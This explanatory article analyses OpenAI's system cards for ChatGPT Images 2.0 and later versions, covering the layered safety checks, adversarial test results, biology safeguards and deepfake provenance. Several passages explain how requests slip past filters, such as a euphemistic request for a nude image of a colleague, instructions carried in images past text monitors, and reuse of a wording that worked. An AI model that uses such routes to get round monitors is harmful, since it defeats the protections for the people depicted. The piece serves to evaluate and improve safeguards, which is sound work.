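# OpenAI's System Card for ChatGPT Images 2.0

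## What is the document, and what safeguards does it describe?

ChatGPT Images 2.0 is an image generator from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Users describe a picture in words, or upload one and ask for changes, and the model produces a new image. OpenAI released the model on 21 April 2026 and published a safety document for it, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), on the same day. The PDF version is five pages long and is titled "System Card: ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Thinking mode". It covers the new risks OpenAI saw in the model, the safeguards OpenAI added, one adversarial test of those safeguards, biological misuse, and ways of marking images as AI-generated.

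A system card is a developer's published account of a deployed AI system's risks, safety tests and safeguards. In the card for its GPT-5.6 language models, OpenAI describes it as a detailed report on how the company studied the models' safety risks before release and what it did about them. OpenAI collects its cards on a website, the Deployment Safety Hub. On the hub's front page, *Deployment safety*, OpenAI says its purpose is to share how its models perform in evaluations, which risks it measures and how it improves over time. The cards are limited because the company that sells the model also picks the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. A card can still be useful because it commits the company to specific claims and numbers that outsiders can compare.

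The card draws on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm and setting safeguards against them. The framework's three categories are biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in a category needs strong safeguards before deployment. For example, OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but found none of them High in self-improvement. For Images 2.0, OpenAI applied High-level safeguards in biology. It excluded cybersecurity and self-improvement, reasoning that image models cannot create and run code in the way those risks require. The card's other concerns, including sexual images and faked photographs of politicians, fall outside these categories and are covered by OpenAI's ordinary usage policies.

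### The model and its two modes

OpenAI claims that Images 2.0 has better world knowledge, follows instructions more closely and renders finer detail, including dense text. The AI news site The Decoder noted a marked improvement in non-Latin scripts. According to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, the model's built-in knowledge now extends to December 2025, which should help most with infographics and teaching material.

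The images also look more realistic, which OpenAI singles out as a new safety problem. It writes that without safeguards, the model would allow more convincing deepfakes, or fabricated images of real people, places or events. Better lettering also affects safety, because a picture with accurate small print can contain instructions.

The model runs in two modes. In instant mode, which OpenAI also calls standard mode or the base model, it generates an image directly from the request. Thinking mode adds reasoning and tools, so the model can search the web, plan the picture and add researched detail to a bare prompt before generating an image. It can also return several images for one prompt. heise online reports a maximum of eight, with characters and objects that stay the same across the series.

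eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* reported that at launch, everyone with ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding app, could use instant mode, including people with free accounts. Thinking mode was limited to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. Developers could build the model into their own software under the name gpt-image-2. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn hostile requests into harmless pictures, so instant mode, which is open to more people, relies more on checks outside the model to stop harmful images.

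### Earlier image models and their safety papers

OpenAI had released image generators under the name DALL·E. In March 2025 it built image generation directly into GPT-4o, then its general model for text, images and sound, and on 25 March it published the *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). GPT-4o already had a card, so the addendum covers only what OpenAI calls marginal risks, meaning those that image generation added. It lists new abilities including photorealistic output, the transformation of pictures that a user uploads, and reliable text inside an image. OpenAI now counts the March 2025 release as version 1.0.

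Images 1.5 followed on 16 December 2025. OpenAI's launch post, *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), describes precise edits, denser text and generation up to four times faster. The limitations it discusses concern picture quality. Safety appears only in the credits, which list 22 people under safety, integrity, policy and trust but don't describe their work.

OpenAI writes in the Images 2.0 system card that the safety stack, meaning all the checks around the image model, has the same foundations as the stack for Images 1.5, with additional safeguards for new risks. OpenAI seems never to have published a card for 1.5. In the PDF, it links the GPT-4o release to its safety paper but Images 1.5 only to the launch post. Readers who want to see the foundations have to go back almost thirteen months, to the GPT-4o addendum, and cannot tell which safeguards arrived with 1.5 and which are new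 in 2.0.

### How a request passes through the checks

If a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version of it, OpenAI says the request is first screened by safety classifiers, which are models trained to sort inputs into allowed and forbidden. This happens before the image model receives anything, and if the classifiers flag the request, the system refuses. OpenAI calls this stage upstream refusal, and it should stop a request this blunt.

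A more careful user might make a vaguer request, such as a summer portrait with as little clothing as the weather calls for. If the classifiers let the text through, the request reaches the image generation system, where OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model as a monitor. OpenAI trained this separate model, which handles both text and images, to reason about content policies. The monitor checks everything that goes into the image tool, including the text for a second time and the photograph, which no earlier check has covered, according to OpenAI's description. If any input breaks policy, generation stops.

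If the inputs pass, the model generates the image. The monitor then checks the image before the user sees it and blocks it if it breaks policy.

Thinking mode complicates the middle of this sequence because the reasoning step may expand the user's prompt, and perhaps add material from the web, before the text reaches the image tool. OpenAI writes that the monitor checks all text and image input to the tool, so it should also check the expanded prompt, though OpenAI doesn't mention search results when describing this check. OpenAI also doesn't explain how the last check handles a series of images. It describes checking a single final image, but thinking mode can return eight, and a comic strip's story can be objectionable even if no single panel is.

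OpenAI does not explain why it checks the image after the prompt has passed, but the reasons are easy to infer. The model fills in details that the prompt leaves out, such as faces, clothes and background, and these can break a rule even when the prompt does not. People who want forbidden images also learn to phrase their requests innocently. The image is often better evidence than the prompt, because a picture of a naked colleague is recognizable whatever euphemism the user typed. Checking prompts is still worthwhile because the image check also makes mistakes. In OpenAI's test, each kind of check caught violating images that the other missed.

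The checks are not fully independent, because the same safety reasoning model blocks both inputs and outputs. A blind spot in its training could let through both a bad request and the resulting image. (OpenAI's overview of the stack mentions image classifiers for uploaded pictures, while the detailed description mentions only the reasoning model. These are probably the same thing.) The upstream classifiers may catch some of what the model misses, but they check only the request, so they can't catch a harmful detail that first appears in the generated image.

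For its test, OpenAI groups the checks into two layers. The prompt layer screens the request before an image is generated, and the image layer uses the safety reasoning model to screen images. OpenAI does not say which layer includes the monitor's second check of the text.

### Three improvements without measurements

OpenAI lists three recent improvements to the stack. It gave the safety reasoning model new training and revised its policies in response to feedback. It now evaluates images by assessing outcomes rather than by "raw taxonomy-matching". It also expanded its live and after-the-fact monitoring, and runs several evaluation stacks for the higher-risk categories involving minors.

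The change in evaluation needs the most explanation. Matching against a taxonomy, here a list of forbidden categories, presumably means asking whether an image fits a label such as violence or sexual content. That method may flag a harmless surgical drawing or battlefield photograph and miss a harmful forged document. An outcome-based evaluation starts from the harm the finished image could do. OpenAI gives no examples, so it is unclear how far its graders have moved from taxonomy matching to outcome-based evaluation.

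The card also gives no measurements of these improvements. It has no figures for the reasoning model before and after the new training, or for how much activity the wider monitoring covers, and it doesn't describe what the evaluation stacks for minors contain or what they found. Its main test compares the two modes of Images 2.0 with each other and includes no earlier model. Comparing with an earlier model would be difficult anyway under the new way of evaluating, because if OpenAI has changed what it counts as a harmful image, the old and new catch rates measure different things. The improvements may well be real, but the card offers no evidence for them beyond OpenAI's own statements.

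OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated 8 September 2026, repeats the three "recent improvements" from the April card in nearly the same words. It adds only that the company has studied how harms show up in production. It is hard to tell from this list what OpenAI improved between April and September.

### What OpenAI changed in later versions

Images 2.5 comes as two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and the faster GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. OpenAI again says that the safety stack builds on the same foundations as the previous version, in this case Images 2.0. The checks still run in the same order. A request can first be refused upstream, then one monitor checks the inputs and another checks the output.

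OpenAI now describes upstream policy checks based on large language models in place of the 2.0 card's safety classifiers, and its overview refers to "special-purpose safety prompts". A conventional classifier learns from labelled examples, whereas a language model can be given the written policy in its instructions, which makes it easier to revise a rule without retraining a model. A language model may also cope better with requests whose meaning depends on the phrasing. OpenAI gives neither reason for the switch, and it does not report what the new checks catch on their own.

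OpenAI now also lists a combined analysis of the uploaded image and the prompt, meant to catch malicious edits. A photograph of a local politician is harmless, and so is a request to add handcuffs and two police officers, but together they can produce a fake image of an arrest. The monitor for Images 2.0 already received both text and images, so OpenAI may have built a new check or may only have described an old one more fully. OpenAI also says it trained the 2.5 monitor to reason about "prompt intent", while the earlier card mentions only content policies. Both changes suggest a move towards judging what a user is trying to do with a picture, which a list of forbidden content captures poorly.

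The 2.5 card also has a section on training data, which the 2.0 card doesn't cover. OpenAI lists three sources: public material from the internet, data it gets through partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. It filters the data to reduce personal information, and uses safety classifiers to help keep out harmful content, including sexual material involving minors. The section gives no dataset names or quantities, so readers can't judge much from it. Filtering the data limits what a model can learn in the first place, unlike the stack, which only controls what goes into and comes out of a finished model.

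Users can also make animated GIFs with Images 2.6, which OpenAI launched on 4 November 2026. According to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026), the model builds each GIF as a set of sequential frames that loop. The news site Arab48, summarising the system card for that version, reports OpenAI's warning that a violation can lie in the motion or the order of the frames rather than in any single frame. Arab48 also reports that OpenAI has added controls for GIFs, some stricter than those for still images, but concedes that such violations remain hard to detect.

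## How well did the safeguards work in OpenAI's own tests?

OpenAI has published two measurements of the Images 2.0 safeguards, one in the April card and one in the September card for Images 2.5, which uses Images 2.0 as the baseline. Both tests used requests written to produce forbidden images. Between 0.8% and 1.7% of the attempts produced a violating image that the safeguards would have let through.

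### The April test

OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts to try to get the model to produce images that break its policies. The prompts covered every safety category OpenAI tracks, and it ran them in both modes. An automated grader, set to a high level of reasoning, judged the images, and OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI doesn't say whether a consensus means a majority or all ten.

OpenAI then worked out whether each layer of the safety stack would have caught each violating image. It scored the layers separately on the same images, so the image layer's score includes requests that the prompt layer would have refused, although in the live product those requests would have stopped at the refusal. The catch rates in the table are shares of the violating images.

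| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Image layer caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Prompt layer caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Only the prompt layer caught | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Either layer caught (combined recall) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Both layers missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
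| Safe outcomes, as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The separate scores suggest that the layers' failures overlap only a little more than they would by chance. In instant mode, the prompt layer caught 60 of the 87 violating images that the image layer missed, or 69%, a little below its 77.2% rate on all violating images. If the layers failed independently, about 20 images would have passed both, but 27 did. In thinking mode, the expected number is 56 and the actual number is 58. The shared reasoning model could have caused far more overlap, so the second layer does seem to add real protection.

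### Why the two modes end up almost level

The chance that an adversarial prompt produces a violating image that the stack misses is the share of images that violate policy times the share of those that the stack misses. In instant mode, 22.0% times 3.9% gives about 0.87%, or one image in 115. In thinking mode, 6.7% times 12.5% gives about 0.84%, or one in 120. The difference is not statistically significant. With only 27 misses, the 95% range for instant mode alone is about 0.6% to 1.3%.

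Thinking mode produces less than a third as many violating images per attempt, but the stack misses them about three times as often. If the stack had caught the same share as in instant mode, only 0.26% of thinking mode's images would have been undetected violations. OpenAI discusses the smaller number of violating images and the final 99.2% in its written analysis, but gives the lower recall of 87.5% only in the table.

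OpenAI credits the smaller number to safe completions, a training method it first used for language models. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier models learned to either answer or refuse each request, so the result depended heavily on phrasing. For example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a fireworks material from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

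Safe-completion training focuses on what the model produces. In the first stage, the model learns from examples when to answer fully, when to give a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and when to refuse and offer alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training reinforces those with a high reward. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *r = h × s*. A perfectly helpful answer that seriously breaks policy gets 1 × 0 = 0. A refusal with useful suggestions might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore gets the highest reward by giving the most helpful answer it can within policy.

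For an image model, this could mean generating a battle scene without the mutilated bodies the user asked for. OpenAI doesn't describe how it adapted the method to images, and Yuan and colleagues tested it on text. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. In a comparison where only the safety training differed, the new method gave safer answers than refusal training to ambiguous requests and did about as well on openly malicious ones.

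They also found that the remaining failures were less severe. If the same is true of images, the violating images that get through in thinking mode are milder than those in instant mode, and the near-tie understates the benefit of thinking mode. For its April figures, OpenAI counted violating images without rating their severity, so the figures can't show whether this is the case.

The counts suggest that the training mostly removes violating images that the stack would have stopped anyway. Out of every 1,000 images, the number of violating ones that the prompt layer would have caught falls from 170 in instant mode to 32 in thinking mode. The number it would have missed falls only from 50 to 35, and the number that pass both layers barely changes, from 8.7 to 8.4.

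OpenAI doesn't explain the drop in recall, but a likely reason is that the violating images left in thinking mode are subtler. The image model can easily recognize a blatant request, which a separate check could also easily catch, and turn it into something harmless. Other causes are possible, since OpenAI doesn't say, for instance, whether it scored the prompt layer on the user's words or on thinking mode's expanded version. If somebody got around the checks, thinking mode would still be the safer of the two, because far fewer of its images violate policy to begin with.

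OpenAI contrasts "22% blocking at the generation layer" in the base model with 6.7% in thinking mode. This could mislead readers, because these figures are the shares of images that violated policy before any blocking. The safety stack would have blocked 21.1% of all images in instant mode and 5.8% in thinking mode.

### What the April figures can support

OpenAI warns twice that its adversarial prompts don't resemble ordinary traffic, so the 0.87% isn't a failure rate for the product. The rate for traffic as a whole is probably lower, since most people ask for nothing forbidden, but the rate for ordinary requests on sensitive subjects may be higher. In the GPT-4o addendum of March 2025, OpenAI also tested prompts modelled on real-world use across its safety categories. With all safeguards on, 93.2% of those had a safe outcome, compared with 97.1% of prompts from people who were deliberately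 attacking the system.

The automated grader is a bigger problem. In instant mode, 2,427 images count as safe only because the grader didn't find a violation. If 1% of them broke policy and the stack missed them too, the number of failures would rise from 27 to 51. Taking ten judgements evens out random mistakes, but it doesn't help when the grader consistently misapplies a policy. The grader and the safety reasoning model may also miss the same violations, and images that both miss are counted as successes. OpenAI reports no comparison with human judgements in the April card, whereas Yuan and colleagues used human reviewers alongside automated graders.

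Measured recall also depends on what "consensus" means. If all ten judgements had to agree, the test would leave out many borderline images, which are presumably the hardest for the stack to catch, and recall would look better than it is.

OpenAI reran the thinking-mode prompts because the first run produced too few violating images to measure recall well. This was sensible, but several images from one prompt are less informative than the same number from different prompts, and a few prompts could account for many of the 58 misses. Two full runs of 3,112 prompts would produce 6,224 images, which leaves 720 of the total unexplained. If OpenAI gave extra runs to prompts that had already produced violating images, the 6.7% is too high.

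Recall also doesn't measure how often the safeguards block acceptable images. Safeguards that blocked every image would have a recall of 100%, so readers need both figures to judge them fairly. OpenAI doesn't report the second figure for Images 2.0, but it reported something close to it for GPT-4o. On prompts from outside testers, OpenAI found that letting the chat model refuse requests, on top of the other safeguards, raised safe outcomes by 1.6 points, from 95.5% to 97.1%. It also lowered the share of acceptable requests that the system didn't refuse by 8.5 points, from 94.1% to 85.6%.

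Those outside testers came from OpenAI's network and from the data company Scale AI. The April card mentions no outside testers for this evaluation. It also doesn't break down results by category. The addendum does, and it gives sample sizes (364 human-curated examples and 927 synthetic ones for erotic content). An average over all categories can hide the stack's poor performance in one of them, and missing a sexual deepfake is a much more serious failure than missing a picture of mild gore.

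### Images 2.0 measured again in September

The Images 2.5 card breaks the results down by category. OpenAI again used prompts designed to produce violating images. For Images 2.0, 75.2% of the results were safe images, 23.1% were blocked attempts, and 1.64% were unsafe images that the stack would have let through. The table gives the rate of unsafe images for all three models and the share of safe images for Images 2.0.

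| Category | Images 2.0, safe images | Images 2.0, unsafe images shown | 2.5 Sunburst, unsafe images shown | 2.5 Flare, unsafe images shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 75.2% | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Hate | 82.7% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 81.6% | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 76.9% | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 76.2% | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
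| Political | 89.4% | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Abuse | 75.4% | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 87.8% | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
| Other | 72.3% | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

Sexual prompts stand out because only about one in ten led to a safe image. The stack blocked 87.6%, so protection in this category depends almost entirely on the checks around the model. Political prompts mostly gave safe images, either because the model softened them or because they were less likely to produce a violation. The "other" category includes religious satire, jailbreak attempts and compromising depictions of real people.

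Some of these rates are based on very small counts. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts, but it can be estimated from the percentages. Every figure in the extremism row fits a set of 39 prompts, so the 2.56% would be a single image. The sexual row fits 193 prompts, with four unsafe images from Images 2.0, one from Sunburst and two from Flare. Counts this small are not a sound basis for ranking the categories.

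The overall 1.64% is almost twice April's 0.87%, but the two figures aren't enough to show that the safeguards became less effective. OpenAI doesn't say whether Images 2.0 ran in instant or thinking mode in September, whether the prompts were the same, or whether the grader again took ten judgements. The company may also have revised its policies between the two tests.

The overall percentages are consistent with a set of 3,112 prompts, the same number as in April. If the set was that size, Images 2.0 produced 51 unsafe images, and the rise from 27 is probably too large to be chance. But a stricter grader or a different mode could explain the rise, even if the safeguards work as well as before.

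### Did Images 2.5 do better?

Comparisons within the September test are more reliable because OpenAI tested all three models on the same prompts. Sunburst let through unsafe images for 1.09% of prompts, Flare for 1.41% and Images 2.0 for 1.64%. To check whether such differences could be due to chance, OpenAI used McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results.

The test uses only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes, for example those where Images 2.0 showed an unsafe image and Sunburst didn't, or the reverse. If the models are equally safe, these prompts should split roughly evenly between the two directions. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one. A probability below 5% conventionally counts as significant.

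The sexual category has too few unsafe images to show that Sunburst is safer than Images 2.0. Images 2.0 produced four and Sunburst produced one. If Sunburst's one failure came on a prompt where Images 2.0 also failed, the models would differ on only three prompts, all in Sunburst's favour. The chance of three coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, which is far above the threshold.

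None of the differences in unsafe images shown was statistically significant, either overall or in any category. OpenAI points this out for the "minor regressions", such as the rise in the wrongdoing category from 2.45% to 3.27% with Flare, but it is also true of the improvements. The models may still differ in safety, since the test could easily miss a real difference with so few failures.

The significant changes were in the other two outcomes. Sunburst and Flare returned safe images for 77.0% and 79.4% of prompts, up from 75.2%, and the stack blocked fewer attempts. OpenAI marks 12 of its 60 comparisons as significant without correcting for their number. We would expect chance alone to produce no more than about three, so the shift from blocked attempts to harmless pictures was probably real. OpenAI also says that its automated labels may contain errors and that results for the smaller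 categories are less precise.

### The figures for Images 2.6

OpenAI ran a similar test for Images 2.6 in November. According to Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), the company used 3,077 difficult prompts, and violating images got past the safeguards in 1.72% of cases (about 53 images) with the new Sunburst and 2.14% (about 66) with the new Flare. Both rates are higher than those of the 2.5 models in September, but the two tests probably used different numbers of prompts, and the prompts themselves may have changed. Arab48 reports that OpenAI compared each model with its 2.5 counterpart and found no significant overall difference.

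OpenAI again cautions that these rates don't measure how often violating images reach real users. Estimating that would also require knowing how many requests are hostile, which neither the April card nor the September card reports. This number could matter a great deal at the product's scale, which OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts at 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, Codex and the API. If one image in 10,000 came from a request as hostile as those in the test, a share chosen here only for illustration, roughly 6,900 to 8,600 violating images would get through every week at the 2.6 rates.

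## Why did OpenAI apply High-level biology safeguards to an image model?

OpenAI gave Images 2.0 the kind of biology safeguards it uses for highly capable text models because an expert judged that a few test images might help a novice make something dangerous. OpenAI did not say that the model had reached the High level in biology. In September it tested the two Images 2.5 models more formally, found that they were below that level, and kept the safeguards anyway.

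### What High capability means in biology

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. "Counterfactual" means that the assistance must go beyond what the same person could get with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, such as search engines.

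The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The High level in biology addresses the risk that terrorist attacks using known agents become more likely and more frequent.

Before releasing a High model, OpenAI has to add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of misuse. It also has to meet a stricter security standard, partly to stop anyone from stealing the model. For each safeguard, the company is supposed to choose how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach.

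The threshold still leaves a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that it's unclear whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. A model that helped only one novice in 10,000 would meet the threshold on the first reading but not on the second.

### How an image can carry instructions

An infographic could explain how to do something dangerous in the same way that furniture instructions explain assembly, by showing the parts, their positions and the order of the steps. The model would need to know the facts and render them legibly, and OpenAI claims that Images 2.0 improved at both.

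Images can also get around safeguards built for text. A monitor that checks only a chatbot's written answers will miss instructions in an image, so a user whose text request is refused could ask for the same instructions as a poster. OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason for its decision, but it's a good reason to protect text and images equally.

OpenAI had already warned in the March 2025 GPT-4o addendum that, without safety controls, the image generator could provide schematics and instructions for making weapons. According to a footnote, the launch nevertheless triggered no Preparedness evaluations beyond those already done for GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but it may have reasoned that the generator was part of a model it had already evaluated, and that images would present the model's knowledge in a new form without adding much to it. The footnote refers to a version of the Preparedness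 Framework that OpenAI replaced three weeks later.

### The April expert review

For Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce images that could help a novice create dangerous substances such as biotoxins. It then asked a bioweapons expert to assess the images. "In limited cases", the expert found them accurate enough "to potentially provide novice uplift on harmful tasks". OpenAI therefore set its safeguards "as if this model were high capability in biology".

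OpenAI applied the safeguards without claiming that the model had crossed the High threshold. The expert found that the model might help with harmful tasks, but that alone wouldn't show it had crossed the threshold, which requires enough help for a novice to create a threat. An accurate image might only repeat what is in a textbook, which would give a novice nothing beyond the 2021 baseline. It might also cover only one step of a long process that requires laboratory skill.

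OpenAI leaves out most of what readers need to judge how serious the finding was. It doesn't report the number of prompts, the number of worrying images or the criteria the expert used. "In limited cases" could mean two images out of ten or two out of 500. OpenAI also doesn't compare the images with a chatbot's written answers, a textbook or a web search, so outside readers can't tell how much the images add to what those sources already provide.

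It's also unclear whether the prompts ran in instant mode or in thinking mode, which can search the web. The framework calls for testing at the most capable settings, on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. If OpenAI tested a model that still turned hostile requests into harmless pictures, the review probably understated what the model could do.

A credible warning from one expert is enough to justify OpenAI's safeguards. If the expert was too pessimistic, the main downside is that the safeguards block some biology diagrams. One expert's opinion would be a much weaker basis for declaring the model safe.

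### An earlier case with more evidence

OpenAI had already applied High safeguards without concluding that a model was High. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for the user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose "a precautionary approach". OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and the agent was slightly better. OpenAI argued that a series of small improvements could carry a model across the threshold. It used nearly the same wording when it treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, as High.

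The evidence about the agent was far more detailed than the evidence about Images 2.0. OpenAI had seven experts each spend three to five hours with a version of the agent trained not to refuse. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried, and saw substantial potential to help users who already had laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. In separate tests by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, the agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had averaged 1.5.

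None of this proved that the agent was High, but readers could see why OpenAI thought it might be. For Images 2.0, readers have one expert's conclusion and no scores. The April card doesn't use the word "precautionary". OpenAI first describes the decision that way five months later, in the Images 2.5 card.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework, argues that biological and cyber misuse seem relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company can then withdraw the model. But OpenAI says in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it isn't acceptable to wait and see whether a biological threat event occurs before deciding what safeguards are sufficient. Withdrawing a model also does nothing about instructions that users have already saved. The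 critique's argument is stronger for attacks that need continuing help from the model, since withdrawal would cut that help off.

### What the safeguards do

OpenAI wrote an image-specific version of its biological safety policy. The safety reasoning model enforces this policy, along with OpenAI's other image policies, on all inputs and outputs.

OpenAI doesn't publish the image policy or explain how it differs from the one for text, but its rules for ChatGPT agent suggest what the policy might allow or block. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable help with research that could serve either medicine or weapons. The agent could still give general scientific explanations. Applied to images, these rules would allow a poster about how vaccines work and block a usable laboratory protocol for modifying a pathogen.

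OpenAI built a set of 772 images to test the monitor. It reports that recall and precision (the share of flagged images that actually break the policy) were "comparable" to those of its similar safeguards for text. OpenAI gives neither figure for images and doesn't say which text results it compared them with.

ChatGPT agent's biology monitor gives a rough idea of how well the image monitor might work. On a deliberately difficult set of text examples, OpenAI measured 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision for the agent's monitor. For every 100 forbidden images, an image monitor that did equally well would catch about 84 and also block about 46 acceptable images. The real figures could be better, since OpenAI may well have improved its text monitors between July 2025 and April 2026.

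The claim about precision is hard to interpret without knowing what was in the test set. OpenAI describes the 772 images as ones that "fell into this risk category". If all of them broke the policy, every flag would be correct and precision would be 100% however bad the monitor was, so the set presumably included acceptable biology images too. Precision depends on how many there were. Suppose a monitor catches 84% of forbidden images and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. With 100 images of each kind, 84 of its 94 flags are correct, a precision of 89%. With 100 forbidden images and 900 acceptable ones, 84 of its 174 flags are correct, a precision of 48%. Comparable precision on two test sets therefore means little unless the sets have similar proportions of forbidden and acceptable images.

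OpenAI also reviews conversations after they take place. Human reviewers and reasoning models with strong biological knowledge check for misuse, and the review also draws on the image monitor's findings. OpenAI suspends some accounts where it detects a continuing pattern of misuse. For its products in general, OpenAI says it may also notify law enforcement in egregious cases.

This second check matters because a determined attacker would probably need more than one image. OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent expected an attacker to need persistent use over weeks or months. If the live monitor missed each forbidden image with a 16% probability, independently of the others, five in a row would get through about once in 9,000 attempts. But an attacker who found a wording that worked would keep using it, so the real chance is higher. Reviewers who look at a whole account are more likely to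 spot such a run than a monitor that judges each request separately.

OpenAI reports no attempt to break the biology safeguards on images. For ChatGPT agent, it recruited 16 experienced testers to look for ways around the safeguards and started a bounty programme for researchers who found one. It gives no separate biology result for either of its general adversarial tests of Images 2.0. The image cards don't mention the security controls that the framework requires at the High level. They show that OpenAI treated Images 2.0 as High when guarding against misuse, but not whether it protected the model from theft to the same standard.

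### What changed in September

For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted biology evaluations it already used for language models, keeping the underlying questions the same. It instructed each image model to draw a picture containing its visible reasoning and a final answer, and graders marked only the answer, using the original criteria. OpenAI concluded that neither Sunburst nor Flare crossed the High threshold in biology.

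OpenAI doesn't name the evaluations or publish any scores, so the models could have fallen just below the threshold or far below it. The method may also underestimate their capabilities, because an image model has to fit its reasoning into a limited space and render the text correctly. A spelling mistake in the final answer could lose a point even if the underlying science was right. OpenAI regards any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do.

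The September result doesn't show that the April expert was wrong. Someone can fail a virology exam and still draw an accurate diagram of one procedure. OpenAI reports no new expert review of infographics and doesn't say that it ran the new tests on Images 2.0. But it presents Images 2.5 as better at accurate infographics, so Images 2.0 would probably have fallen below the threshold too. If so, the April safeguards went further than the framework required.

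OpenAI's treatment of cybersecurity changed more. In April, OpenAI had relied on its argument about creating and running code. That argument has some merit because OpenAI defines High capability in cyber largely in terms of automation, such as a model that carries out whole attacks or finds and exploits vulnerabilities by itself. A picture can't run a program, whereas biological instructions can be dangerous as soon as a person reads them. But a picture can contain code that a user can copy, so the argument was weaker on creating code than on running it.

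In September, OpenAI kept the argument only for AI self-improvement and tested cyber with the same picture-based method it used for biology. Both models were below High in cyber as well. OpenAI doesn't explain the change or publish the scores, but a test is still a better basis than an argument.

### A precedent that outlasted its evidence

OpenAI reached the same conclusion in both fields but applied High-level safeguards only to biology. It says it took "a precautionary approach", "as done in GPT-Images 2.0". The April decision can explain the difference, which the test results can't, perhaps together with a belief that biological attacks would do more damage.

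Keeping the safeguards is easy to defend. OpenAI had already built them, and removing them based on one new kind of test would be risky if that test underestimates the models' capabilities. But the safeguards also block some harmless diagrams that teachers, students and scientists request. OpenAI doesn't publish how often this happens or say what evidence would persuade it to relax the policy.

The precedent also makes High-level safeguards a weaker sign of a model's capability in biology. OpenAI has now applied them to an agent that it thought was near the threshold, to an image model that worried one expert, and to two image models that tested below the threshold. Readers have to judge capability from the evaluations, which OpenAI described in much less detail for its image models than for ChatGPT agent.

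With Images 2.6, the biology policy would also have to cover animated GIFs. ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) mentions animated storyboards as one use, and a format that shows steps in order also suits instructions. OpenAI's safety hub says the 2.6 card covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. That description doesn't mention biology or cybersecurity, so it doesn't show whether the precaution continues.

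## How does the card deal with deepfakes, and how was it received?

The only danger OpenAI names in its list of new safety challenges for Images 2.0 is that more realistic images could make deepfakes more convincing. OpenAI relies on a ban, its safety stack, and two marks that identify an image as AI-generated. It published no separate results for deepfakes. In outside tests, ChatGPT readily made fake news posts, and X removed one of the two marks from every image researchers collected there.

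### The ban and its limits

OpenAI warns of "political, sexual, or otherwise sensitive imagery of real people, places or events". This would include a photograph of a flooded station that never flooded. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of how fabricated images come to pass as evidence, that Google withdrew an image tool from Google Earth in 2026 after misleading reconstructions of places spread from it.

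OpenAI says that deepfakes break its usage policies and that its checks on prompts and images help stop them. It doesn't explain how the checks recognize a real person or how they treat satire. The September card has figures for sexual and political prompts, but the sexual figures don't isolate deepfakes because a sexual image can show an invented person. OpenAI puts fabricated depictions of real people in the mixed "other" category, so outsiders can't tell how often a deepfake gets through.

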